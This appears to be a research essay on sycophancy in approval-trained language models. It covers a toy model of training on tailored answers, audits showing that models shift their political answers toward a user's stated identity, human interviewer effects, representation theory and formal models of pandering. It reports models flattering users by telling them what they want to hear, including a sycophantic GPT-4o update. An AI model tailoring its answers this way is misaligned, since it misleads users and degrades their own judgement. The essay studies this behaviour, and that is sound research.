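These findings suggest two predictions for approval-trained models. Tailoring for reward might leave the model's underlying view intact, as payment left people's memories intact. The model would learn to answer liberals and conservatives differently, but answer as before when it had no cue to the user's politics. Alternatively, training on tailored answers might change the answers the model gives everyone, as preparing a case shifts a debater's views.

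Neither prediction requires a model to trust its users or want to connect with them. It is enough to ask what training does to the weights, and a deliberately simple model shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose that the chance of an answer in favour of more border spending is

P(more spending) = σ(b + w·c),

where σ is the function used earlier to turn scores into probabilities. The cue c is +1 for a self-described conservative, −1 for a self-described liberal, and 0 when the user gives no hint. The number w measures tailoring, and b alone fixes the neutral answer. Now train on examples in which every conservative gets "more" and every liberal gets "less", with conservatives making up a share q of the examples.

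Each example changes b as well as w, because the two numbers jointly produce the answer. As training makes the tailored answers nearly perfect, w keeps growing and b approaches

½ · ln(q / (1 − q)).

With equal groups this is 0, so the neutral answer drifts toward 50:50, and a model that began by favouring more spending 88% of the time would lose most of that preference. If 80% of the examples come from conservatives, b approaches 0.69 and the model favours more spending in about 67% of its neutral answers. If the same mix of answers had gone to users regardless of their politics, the figure would have been 80%. Part of the change therefore depends on the cues, and the rest affects the model's answers to everyone.

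A real language model has billions of weights and could learn to treat prompts with political cues as a separate case, leaving its neutral answers unchanged. The penalty for drifting from the starting model would also limit the change. But the example shows that neutral answers can shift without anything resembling conviction, because the model uses the same weights for every user.

The test is to ask neutral questions after training on tailored answers. It would need several copies of one model.

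1. **Before training**, researchers ask each contested question many times in new conversations, with no identity cue. Even an indirect hint could spoil the measurement, just as an interviewer's identity can shift the answers people give in a survey.

2. **Training** gives one copy answers tailored to equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. A second copy gets the same answers and the same cues, shuffled so that they match only by chance. A third gets tailored answers with one group in the majority.

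3. **After training**, researchers repeat the neutral questions and compare the copies.

If the default answer did not shift in any of the copies with tailored answers, the payment result would be the better guide. If it shifted only in the third copy, the makeup of the audience would be the cause. If it shifted in the first copy but not in the second, that would show that tailoring itself had changed it.

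Researchers should ask questions of fact as well as opinion, because Todorov's participants corrected their impressions while their memories stayed biased. A model might similarly keep declining to take a side on immigration but describe the evidence more selectively.

### Evidence from language models

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of dissonance in a language model. It tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would evaluate Vladimir Putin differently after writing an essay for or against him, not whether it would come to believe something it had said to please a listener. In two preregistered studies, the model's evaluations moved in the direction of the essay, and they moved much further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice about which essay to write. The researchers compared this with human dissonance and suggested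 that the model had a functional analogue of a self, though they left the mechanism open.

One objection is that the essay was still part of the conversation when GPT-4o evaluated Putin. A model trained to continue text should give a rating that fits the text so far, and a writer who has just praised Putin is likely to rate him well. A new conversation, without the essay, would have started from the old position. In people, the essay and the attitude are separate enough that a change in one is evidence about the other, but GPT-4o's essay was part of the input that produced its rating.

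The effect of choice is harder to explain in this way, because the model wrote an essay in either case. But GPT-4o's training data included a great deal of writing about psychology, in which free choice is a standard ingredient of dissonance, so the model may have reproduced a pattern from descriptions of people. The 39-laboratory study makes this more plausible, since free choice had no detectable effect on the nearly 3,000 students who wrote essays for it.

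No published experiment seems to have fully compared a model's neutral answers before and after training on politically tailored ones. The closest evidence is about style. Kou's group rewarded a small model for matching users' dialect, and it also began to use some dialect with standard-English users. But a habit of wording may spread more easily than a political position.

Perez and colleagues found that more RLHF training led models to express stronger views on gun rights and immigration. This shows that training on approval can change a model's political answers, but the finding doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because raters might have liked those views themselves.

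Some evidence also suggests that language models show something like the payment result. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour, including sycophancy, while adding an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asked for it. When the instruction was removed, these models showed less of the behaviour than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. Like the money in the 2008 experiment, the instruction supplied an outside reason for the tailored answer. This probably happens without any loss of trust, because an instruction to agree with the user already makes agreement likely, so training changes less in the weights that also produce the neutral answer.

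## Survey answers that change with who is asking

When White South Africans were surveyed about life since apartheid, 17% of those with White interviewers said it was better than before, compared with 45% of those with Black interviewers. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect, a change in answers caused by who the interviewer is or seems to be. Unlike participants in the saying-is-believing experiments, who were told the listener's attitude, survey respondents usually have to guess it from the interviewer's skin colour, clothes, name or accent. A language model given only a party label is in a similar position, and so, perhaps, is a model that answers a questionnaire without any label.

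### The size and pattern of the shifts

In one of the earliest examples, reported by Herbert Hyman and his colleagues, Black respondents in Memphis during the Second World War expressed more patriotic feelings to White interviewers than to Black ones. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse (1971) analysed 1968 interviews with Black respondents and found that the interviewer's race affected even answers about favourite actors. Respondents named more Black actors and fewer White ones to a Black interviewer.

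White respondents also adjust their answers to the interviewer. Hatchett and Schuman's *White Respondents and Race-of-Interviewer Effects* found that White people in the 1971 Detroit Area Study expressed more support for interracial marriage and integrated schools when the interviewer was Black. In a US telephone survey, Emily Kane and Laura Macaulay (1993) found that where the interviewer's gender made a difference, both men and women gave more egalitarian answers to female interviewers.

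In *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects*, Blaydes and Gillum (2013) surveyed about 1,200 women in Greater Cairo, varying only whether the interviewer wore an Islamic headscarf. Muslim women described themselves as more religious to interviewers wearing one, and Coptic Christian women as less religious. The effects were largest among younger, poorer and less educated women. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* analyses a 2013 survey in Tunisia, where respondents also gave more religious answers to veiled interviewers. The interviewers' own religious attitudes had a separate effect.

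The widest comparison, *Who's Asking?* (Adida, Ferree and colleagues, 2016), covers about 33,000 interviews in 14 African countries. It collects the ethnic identities of more than 1,100 interviewers and compares them with the respondents'. The South African result above comes from this article, which also gives examples from Uganda and Kenya.

| Respondents | Answer | Interviewer from own group | Interviewer from another group |
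|---|---|---|---|
| White South Africans | Life is better than under apartheid | 17% | 45% |
| Ugandans | More attached to ethnic group than to nation | 23% | 17% |
| Kenyans | Trust Kenyans from other ethnic groups | 26% | 35% |

On average across the 14 countries, the interviewer's ethnicity had modest effects on answers, but the effects in South Africa were up to ten times larger. White respondents there rated their racial group's economic position a standard deviation more positively when a Black interviewer asked. In the other countries too, the effects came mainly from pairs of interviewers and respondents whose ethnic groups had a history of political rivalry.

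These shifts are usually largest on questions that concern the interviewer's own group, but they also appear on others. Adida and colleagues found the largest average effect on the question of whether the government treats the respondent's ethnic group unfairly. But people also expressed more approval of the president, and were more likely to say they had voted, when the interviewer came from another ethnic group. Darren Davis found that answers to over 60% of the attitude questions in the 1984 National Black Election Study varied with the interviewer's race. *Be Wary of Those Who Ask* reports on a large Ugandan experiment that paired interviewers and respondents at random. The interviewer made very little difference to the answers to many questions but could account for over 30% of the variation in answers about political preferences.

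### Different answers or different respondents?

An apparent interviewer effect can arise even if everybody answers honestly. Suppose that 95% of Black voters and 45% of White voters support Barack Obama. If 20% of the people who agree to talk to Black interviewers are Black, those interviewers will record 55% support for him. If only 10% of the people who agree to talk to White interviewers are Black, the White interviewers will record 50%, and the 5-point gap will come entirely from who took part.

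In *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes examined 36 surveys conducted by three polling organisations before the 2008 US presidential election. They found that Black interviewers recorded more support for Obama than White interviewers did, because a larger share of the Black interviewers' respondents were Black. The difference did not require anyone to misreport how they intended to vote.

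Random assignment solves much of this problem. If a coin toss decides which interviewer visits each household, the two sets of households should be alike on average, so the interviewer is the only systematic difference between them. But people can still refuse one interviewer more often than the other, so researchers need to assign interviewers after people have agreed to take part, or check that refusals don't differ between interviewers.

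Adida and colleagues could not rely on random assignment. In South Africa, the organisers wanted people to be able to speak their home language, so 82% of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer, when chance would have produced fewer than 5%. The researchers adjusted for region, ethnic group and other influences on the pairing. They also compared the answers that respondents from different groups gave to the same interviewer, and most of the results held up. Refusals to be interviewed were not significantly related to whether the interviewer shared the person's ethnicity, and respondents skipped about 2.7% of questions either way. This makes recruitment an unlikely explanation for the African results, though an experiment would be more decisive.

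### Politeness, fear and inferred expectations

Politeness is the simplest explanation for many of these shifts. Most people avoid insulting a stranger's group to the stranger's face, which could be why White people in Detroit told Black interviewers that they supported integration. Politeness accounts well for shifts on questions about the interviewer's group, but less well for other shifts.

Fear gives respondents a stronger reason to hide their views. In *The Direction of Race of Interviewer Effects Among African-Americans* (1997), Davis argued that Black Americans concealed their political beliefs from White interviewers out of fear or intimidation, continuing an older habit of appeasing White people. Fear also plausibly explains the answers in wartime Memphis, where it could have been dangerous for a Black respondent to seem disloyal in front of a White stranger, but it is a poor explanation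 for the answers of White respondents in Detroit.

A respondent may also guess what the interviewer thinks and lean toward it. Black South Africans rated their Black president's performance lower when a White interviewer asked. A guess that the interviewer disliked the governing party would explain this, whereas politeness toward White people doesn't require it. Adida and colleagues suggest instead that Black respondents felt a need to play down their praise for "their" party. In practice the motives overlap. The Coptic women in Cairo may have guessed that a veiled interviewer would prefer a less devout Christian and also worried about what would happen if they disappointed her.

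Some answers don't look like attempts to please. Black South Africans were more willing to tell a White interviewer that they had gone without food. Adida and colleagues speculate that they wanted to remind White people that inequality had outlasted apartheid. Other shifts may be sincere. Kim and colleagues describe a priming account in which a friendly, competent Black interviewer brings favourable thoughts about Black people to mind, and a respondent with no settled opinion uses those thoughts to form one.

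Familiarity with the interviewer also matters. Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned small-business owners in Uganda to either an interviewer who had surveyed them before or a new one. Most answers hardly differed, but respondents gave more socially desirable answers to new interviewers.

Of these explanations, inferred expectations apply most easily to language models, because a model can detect cues about which answer the user would like, and doing so does not require fear.

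### Survey remedies and their limits

With **self-administration**, respondents fill in a form or answer on a screen, so there is no interviewer to offend. Pollsters tried versions of this early on, and NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a report from a research programme that Hyman led, includes a comparison of secret and open ballots in a Gallup survey. But respondents have to be able to read, which often rules the method out in the African countries that Adida and colleagues studied. Respondents will also still have some idea of who wants the answers, and in the African surveys, answers varied with who respondents believed had sent the interviewer.

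Randomly assigning interviewers lets researchers measure the effect but doesn't remove it. If half of the White South Africans had spoken to Black interviewers and half to White ones, the survey would have recorded 31% saying that life had improved, an average that matches neither group's answers.

A survey that matched interviewers to respondents by race or ethnicity would have recorded 17%. But people may also exaggerate their loyalty to their group when a fellow member is listening, so that figure may not reflect honest answers. Adida and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show which kind of interviewer causes the bias.

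Matching is also less reliable by telephone. At the end of a telephone survey, Pew Research Center (2017) asked 3,769 Americans to guess their interviewer's race, and many guessed wrong. In a similar survey by Gallup, 68% guessed correctly. Gallup had Black interviewers conduct at least a quarter of the interviews so that it could compare answers both by the interviewer's actual race and by the race respondents perceived.

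**Indirect questions** hide the individual's answer. In the randomised response method, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, a private random device tells each respondent to react to either "I hold this view" or "I do not hold this view". The interviewer hears "true" or "false" without knowing which statement it refers to. If the first statement comes up with probability p, and a share s of people hold the view, the share who say "true" should be

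t = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s),

so the researcher can recover

s = (t − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.7 and 42% of respondents saying "true", the estimate is 30%. The random device protects privacy but adds noise, so the researcher in this example would need about seven times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question that everybody answered honestly. Respondents must also understand the procedure and trust it.

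### Changing who asks a language model

Researchers often measure a language model's political leaning by scoring its answers to a questionnaire, and they usually find that it leans left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether this result depends on who the model thinks is asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

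They used three sets of questions: the 62 items of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz; 25 from Pew's Political Typology quiz; and 1,540 from Pew's surveys of the American public. For the survey questions, they also had Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so they calculated how far each model's answer was from each party's along the ordered response options and recorded which party was closer.

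Given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the Pew survey questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated those 500 questions and the two quizzes, adding a sentence about the asker before each question. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

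In a further test on the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear, and then asked for its own answer.

| Asker's stated identity | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats | Replies saying that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

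The first column gives the range across the six models, and the second gives the average. The conservative cue cut the Democratic share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most of the 500 questions. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o was the only model to stay on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

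A model could misread the sentence about a conservative Republican as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains the whole effect, and results from two milder versions of the sentence support their doubt. The asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in one version and at the progressive Center for American Progress in the other. Neither version sounds like a request to play a role, but both produced the same pattern on a smaller scale.

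As with human interviewers, the models' answers shifted more when the asker's identity was more relevant to the question. The conservative cue moved their answers about three times as far on the 30 most partisan questions as on the full 500. Part of that difference is built into the measure, because the parties' answers are furthest apart on those 30. The experiment did not test whether a party label also changes answers on questions that don't divide the parties.

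### Does an anonymous questionnaire have an implied asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual questionnaire is not neutral. On their account, a model infers that a researcher is asking, assumes the researcher wants a left-leaning answer, and partly adjusts its answer to match. The alternative is that models have a stable left-leaning default and depart from it when a user claims a different identity.

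The large conservative shift isn't evidence for one of these accounts over the other, because both predict it. By Törnberg and Schimmel's distance measure, it was eight times the progressive shift. The small progressive shift doesn't favor one account either, because a model that already gives the most Democratic answer to a question can't move further left. Its distance from Democrats also can't fall to zero, since they disagree among themselves.

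Based on the midpoint of each range in the table, the progressive cue moved the models about 58% of the way from their starting point to 100% Democratic, and the conservative cue moved them about 61% of the way to 0% Democratic. By this rough measure, the two cues were about equally powerful.

Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative cue (r = 0.80). They argue that models with firm left-wing views should have resisted the cue more. But a default leaning needn't be firm, and anything that brings models from different starting points close together will produce this correlation. With only six models, a correlation of this size also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

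The expected-answer test is better evidence for an implied asker. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time, so they did associate the bare questionnaire with a left-leaning preference. But this doesn't show that the expectation produced their own survey answers. A model might attribute its default answer to the asker, just as people often assume others share their opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a model's report about an asker may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

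Another of their tests makes the expectation harder to interpret. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Yet the models rated this person's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), where 4 is the midpoint. It isn't obvious why the models would expect someone so near the center to want Democratic answers.

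The most direct test is to replace the implied researcher with someone else. Telling the models that an academic was auditing them made almost no difference. They may have already assumed this, or it may not have affected their answers. Törnberg and Schimmel then tried an "ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a survey from the mail. If the left lean were mostly an accommodation to a researcher, it should have shrunk considerably with these askers.

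On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democrats' answers hardly changed when the asker was an ordinary American (up 0.035), a retiree (up 0.032) or a student (down 0.008). It rose by 0.469 when the asker was a conservative Republican. So for most of these models, a stable default leaning explains the results better than tailoring to an implied researcher does.

GPT-5 is a partial exception. Its distance from Democrats rose by 0.143 when the asker was the ordinary American and by 0.113 when it was the retiree, roughly a fifth of its shift for the conservative. DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly toward Democrats for all three askers. The implied asker may affect some models but not others, though these tests used only 30 questions, each asked twice.

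None of this shows that a model has a political position independent of context. Adida and colleagues raise the same doubt about people, whose opinions may really change with the company they are in. But a leaning can still be stable if it persists across askers who give no hint of their politics, even if it changes in other contexts. An experiment on finished models can't show whether training on approval created the leaning or the deference.

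Researchers could separate the two accounts by changing only what the asker expects. A pollster might say that most people she has surveyed gave the conservative answer, or that most gave the liberal one, without mentioning her own party. If the left lean comes from guessing what a pollster wants to hear, her remark should shift it substantially. Researchers would also need to ask some questions with known factual answers, because a model might reasonably treat other people's answers as evidence.

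## Delegates and trustees: when following the public is a duty

The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit gave more conservative answers when the asker was a conservative. Whether that was a fault depends on what a model owes the person asking. Political theorists have long argued over what elected representatives owe their constituents. A trustee follows their own judgement of constituents' interests, while a delegate has a duty to follow constituents' wishes and is not at fault for voting as the public wants.

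### Burke and the case for instructions

Bristol elected two members of parliament in November 1774, Edmund Burke and Henry Cruger, who came from the same party according to Bristol Ideas' *Edmund Burke* (2022). They disagreed about whether a member should follow voters' instructions on how to vote. Cruger had told the electors that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke replied in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative should give voters' wishes great weight and put their interests before his own. But he argued that a representative also owes voters his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

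Burke gave two main reasons. First, lawmaking depends on argument, and a member bound by instructions has decided before hearing any, on the orders of people who might be 300 miles from the debate. Second, Parliament acts for the whole nation, so a member should resist a local interest that plainly conflicts with the general good. A member could accept one reason without the other, for example by thinking for himself but only about what was good for Bristol.

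Burke granted that if government were purely a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. A defender of delegates can build on that concession, because many political choices depend on what people value. A representative has no special knowledge of whether a town would rather have lower taxes or a larger library. Voters also find it hard to tell a representative's independent judgement from self-interest or loyalty to a patron. If they give instructions, they can check the representative's votes against them.

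Both sides can draw on Burke's later career. He angered Bristol's voters by supporting, among other things, freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics. The editor's introduction to Econlib's edition of *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol* suggests that he may well have been right and the voters wrong. But he could not win in 1780, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. His case shows that voters can lose a trustee who was right, and that a patron can keep a trustee in parliament without their support.

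### Independence with reasons

Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives must act independently in their constituents' interest while remaining responsive to them, so theorists should not choose between the two models. She reasoned that a representative who only carries out orders is a tool, and that one who always ignores constituents does not recognisably represent them. In her view, representatives may depart from constituents' wishes, but they should be able to explain why those wishes conflict with constituents' interests.

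The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests. Without such an explanation, a representative can find a reason for almost anything. Her test still rules out concealment, because constituents can't assess the reasons for a departure they don't know about.

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes several ways in which American legislators relate to voters. In **promissory representation**, voters judge legislators by whether they keep their campaign promises. In **anticipatory representation**, legislators try to do what voters will approve of at the next election. Voters may know more by then, which gives legislators a reason to inform them, but also to manipulate them. In **gyroscopic representation**, legislators follow their own principles, and voters rely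 on having picked someone who shares theirs. Mansbridge considers all three legitimate.

Anticipatory representation most closely matches an approval-trained model, because training rewards the model for answers that somebody is expected to like. But a legislator may have years to persuade voters that an unpopular decision was right, while a rater usually judges an answer without seeing its consequences. A developer that publishes rules for its model makes something closer to a campaign promise. If the model also learns to follow those rules however users react, it resembles a gyroscopic representative.

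### Rehfeld's three questions

Andrew Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, argued that the words "delegate" and "trustee" each combine answers to three separate questions.

1. **Whose good does the representative pursue?** It could be the good of the whole nation or only of the constituency.
2. **Whose judgement decides what serves that good?** Representatives could rely on their own judgement or on their constituents'.
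3. **How responsive is the representative to sanction?** Some would change their vote to keep their seat, and others would not.

Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight types of representative. A member who studies a tariff bill and then votes for whatever helps her district's steelworkers uses her own judgement like a trustee, but she doesn't share Burke's aim of serving the whole nation. James Madison is also hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as an advocate of delegates, yet in *Federalist* No. 10 he hoped that representatives would "refine and enlarge the public views".

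### What citizens want

The 2012 European Social Survey asked what a government should do when it disagrees with what most people think is best for the country, and most respondents said it should change its plans. Rosset, Giger and Bernauer (2017) analysed the survey in *I, the People?* and found that this preference partly reflected self-interest. People were keener on the government following the majority when that was likely to bring policy closer to their own views.

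In the United States, the answer also varies by party. Barker and Carman (2012) report in *Representing Red and Blue* that Democrats tend to prefer delegates and Republicans trustees, a difference they link to traditional religious belief. It probably varies by issue too. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse (2002) argue in *Stealth Democracy* that most Americans care strongly about only a few issues and would leave the rest to people who were not self-serving.

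Voters may also accept more independence than they ask for. In the field experiments reported in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017), US state legislators sent constituents letters whose content the researchers varied at random. Constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. Those who had opposed the position didn't think less of the legislator for taking it. These results are encouraging for trustees but less so on Pitkin's view, because voters who don't demand reasons give representatives little incentive to supply good ones. If raters behave similarly, their approval will be a poor guide to whether a model has justified its answer.

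### Pandering requires a duty of judgement

Going along with an audience despite knowing better is pandering only if the audience was owed independent judgement. Suppose residents want a park, and a councillor who would prefer a library votes for the park. She has deferred to them on a decision they were entitled to make.

Now suppose she has an engineer's report showing that the site is contaminated and keeps quiet because the park is popular. She is pandering, because the residents were relying on her to use what she knew.

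A strict delegate might feel bound to vote for the park even then. But the residents only told her how to vote, so she can follow their instruction and still warn them about what the report says. Respecting people's choices doesn't require going along with their factual mistakes, and a language model can likewise help with a user's plan while correcting a false belief behind it.

### Three requests to an assistant

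Rehfeld's questions show why the right amount of deference depends on the request. His question about sanctions needs some adjustment, because a user cannot vote a chatbot out. A bad rating may affect later training, but within a conversation the nearest equivalent to being voted out is the user's displeasure.

| Request | Whose good? | Whose judgement? | Should the user's displeasure change the answer? |
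|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a partisan speech | The user's cause, within limits that protect other people | The user's on the position, the assistant's on factual accuracy | Yes on argument and tone, no on the facts |
| State a fact | The user and anyone else who relies on the answer | The assistant's, based on the evidence | No, though new evidence should |
| Advise on a vote | The user and others affected, as the user weighs them | The user's on values and the final choice, the assistant's on likely effects | Yes on priorities, no on likely effects |

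An assistant can write speeches both for and against tighter border controls, because each user chooses which side to argue. But if a user asks it to include an invented crime statistic, the assistant should object, because the speech's audience has not agreed to be misled.

Voting advice is harder because good advice can depend on the user's priorities. A tenant and a landlord who ask whether to support a cap on rent increases might need different advice, but the account of what the cap would do to rents and new construction should be the same for both. A paired-prompt audit could check whether a model's advice depends on users' priorities or their party by giving it prompts from two users with identical priorities but different party labels.

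### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, OpenAI intended researchers and data labellers to use the first draft, published in May 2024, as guidelines for RLHF. Such rules can change which answers earn approval, because a rater who applies them may mark down an answer they personally enjoyed.

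OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied a major revision in February 2025, says that models should be objective by default and help users make their own decisions without steering them with an agenda. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the revised guidelines as saying an assistant should be like "a firm sounding board" and not a sponge that hands out praise. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

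Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rules, which include presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, taking an objective point of view, not lying and not being sycophantic. These rules fit the three requests fairly well. Under them, an assistant can write the partisan speech, but it should defer to the evidence on facts and let the user decide how to vote.

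All four of those rules have "user-level" authority, which ranks below instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that developers may override the default of objectivity, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit intentional deception. A developer could build a chatbot that favours one side of a contested question. Users might mistake it for an independent adviser, so it serves them honestly only if they know which side it favours.

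The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes a similar distinction. It tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug as asked. The constitution also warns against sycophancy and tells Claude to be "diplomatically honest" instead of "dishonestly diplomatic". On contested political questions, Claude should by default keep its opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

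OpenAI also aims for political reticence in a research paper on measuring and reducing bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press report on the paper, notes that the paper never defines bias. The company instead measures whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional political language, or covers contested topics one-sidedly. The amplification measure is the most relevant to deference, because a model can escalate a user's anger without stating a position.

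Publishing rules for models doesn't guarantee that the models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI has released its own compliance tests, but acknowledges that they use few prompts relative to the range of situations the rules cover.

### The objection that nobody elected the model

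Bristol's voters elected Burke, but nobody elected chatbots or the private company employees who decide when they should resist their users. A developer's political judgement can also reach far more people than any one legislator's. One could therefore argue that a model that exercises judgement imposes its developer's opinions, and that deferring to users would be more democratic.

The objection is persuasive about values but much weaker about facts. A model has no mandate to tell a user which candidate deserves to win, which is a good reason for the political reticence that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for. But when an assistant states a fact, the user can reject it, whereas a trustee's vote in parliament binds constituents. Patients don't elect their doctors either, but they still expect an honest diagnosis. Deference would not remove the developer's influence, because the developer would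 have chosen to train for it. Users who hear only what they already believe are also less able to decide for themselves.

A defender can add that the rules are public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour, and some of the Spec's September 2025 revisions drew on public input. But OpenAI conceded in February 2025 that its pilot studies, with about 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Consultation also gives the public no power to remove anyone. Dissatisfied users can switch assistants, which is a little like choosing a gyroscopic representative, but the comparison holds only if they can tell how the assistants differ.

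The objection becomes stronger again when an assistant can act as well as advise, because a user can ignore a bad recommendation but not a payment the assistant has already sent. Here OpenAI's rules are closer to the delegate model. Since September 2025, OpenAI has compared the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. The assistant should also minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. Like the councillor with the engineer's report, it can follow the user's instructions and still owe the user a warning about the consequences.

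## Why officials choose popular options they think are wrong

The councillor who keeps quiet about the contaminated site is gambling that residents won't learn about the contamination before the next election. If they do, she may lose her seat, but otherwise the popular park will help her keep it. Political economists have used formal models of such gambles to predict when officials will go along with voters against their own information and when they will resist.

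One of these economists, Kenneth Shotts, gives Earl Warren as a real example. According to Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, Warren denounced a plan to make University of California faculty sign loyalty oaths when he was governor of California. Seven months later, when his opponent in the 1950 election was making an issue of Communist infiltration, he championed a law that required an oath from every state employee. Polls showed that the public favoured anti-Communist legislation. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. Later writings are imperfect evidence of what he believed in 1950, but his opposition to the earlier oath also suggests that he thought the law was wrong.

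### Competence, challengers and results

In an influential 2001 model of pandering by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, an incumbent chooses between two policies, one of which voters think is more likely to be right. She has private information about which policy would serve them better, and that information is more accurate if she is competent. Voters can't observe her competence directly, so they infer it from her choice and, if they learn the policy's result before the election, from that result too. They re-elect her if she seems more likely to be competent than the challenger.

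A hypothetical example shows how this can lead to pandering. Suppose the popular policy has a 60% chance of being right and half of incumbents are competent. Competent officials always know which policy is right, and the others get it right 75% of the time. Voters expect all officials to follow their own information.

Competent officials will then choose the popular policy 60% of the time and the others 55%. A popular choice therefore raises the chance that the incumbent is competent from 50% to 52%, and an unpopular choice lowers it to 47%. If voters learn that she chose correctly, the chance rises to 57%. If they learn that she chose wrongly, it falls to zero, because competent officials never make mistakes in this example. Her best strategy for winning depends on the challenger.

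| Chance that the challenger is competent | When voters re-elect the incumbent | What helps her to win |
|---|---|---|
| Below 47% | Unless they learn that she was wrong | Following her information |
| 47–52% | After a popular choice, unless they learn it was wrong; after an unpopular choice, only if they learn it was right | Choosing the popular policy, if voters are unlikely to learn the result |
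| 52–57% | Only if they learn that she was right | Following her information |
| Above 57% | Never | Nothing |

Only an incumbent in a close race has a reason to pander. With a comfortable lead, she can make an unpopular choice and still expect to win. If she is behind, she needs a visible success, and she is most likely to get one by doing what she thinks is right, so even an unpopular policy can improve her chance of re-election. Shotts calls it leadership when an official serves voters' interests against their wishes.

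The example doesn't work out the equilibrium, in which voters' expectations must match what officials do. If the less competent officials often pandered and the competent ones didn't, an unpopular choice would become better evidence of competence, and voters would punish it less. This limits how much pandering can persist.

The 2001 model can also produce "fake leadership", an unpopular choice that the incumbent's own information suggests is wrong. Devdariani (2022) notes in *Agency Problems in Political Science* that this requires voters to be more likely to learn the result of one policy than of the other. Suppose that an incumbent in the third row of the table thinks the popular policy has an 82% chance of being right, but voters have a 10% chance of learning its result before the election and a 90% chance of learning the unpopular policy's result. Her chance of re-election is about 8%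 with the popular policy (0.82 × 0.10) and about 16% with the unpopular one (0.18 × 0.90), so she is more likely to be re-elected if she chooses the policy she thinks is wrong.

### The threshold for pandering

A single decision rarely settles a real election, so it is more realistic to let each choice raise or lower the incumbent's chances. The following numbers are a simplification for a close race and not the equilibrium of any published model. Let q be the chance that voters learn the result before the election. The chance of re-election is

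0.7 − 0.5q after the popular wrong choice, and

0.3 + 0.6q after the unpopular right choice.

If voters never learn the result, an incumbent who panders has a 70% chance of re-election, and an honest one has 30%. If voters always learn it, the chances are 20% and 90%. When voters learn the result with probability q, the two choices are equally good at 1.1q = 0.4, so pandering gives the better chance when q is below about 0.36.

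An official who also cares about the policy panders in fewer cases. If she would give up 20 percentage points of her chance of re-election to do the right thing, she panders only when q is below about 0.18. If she would give up more than 40 points, she never panders.

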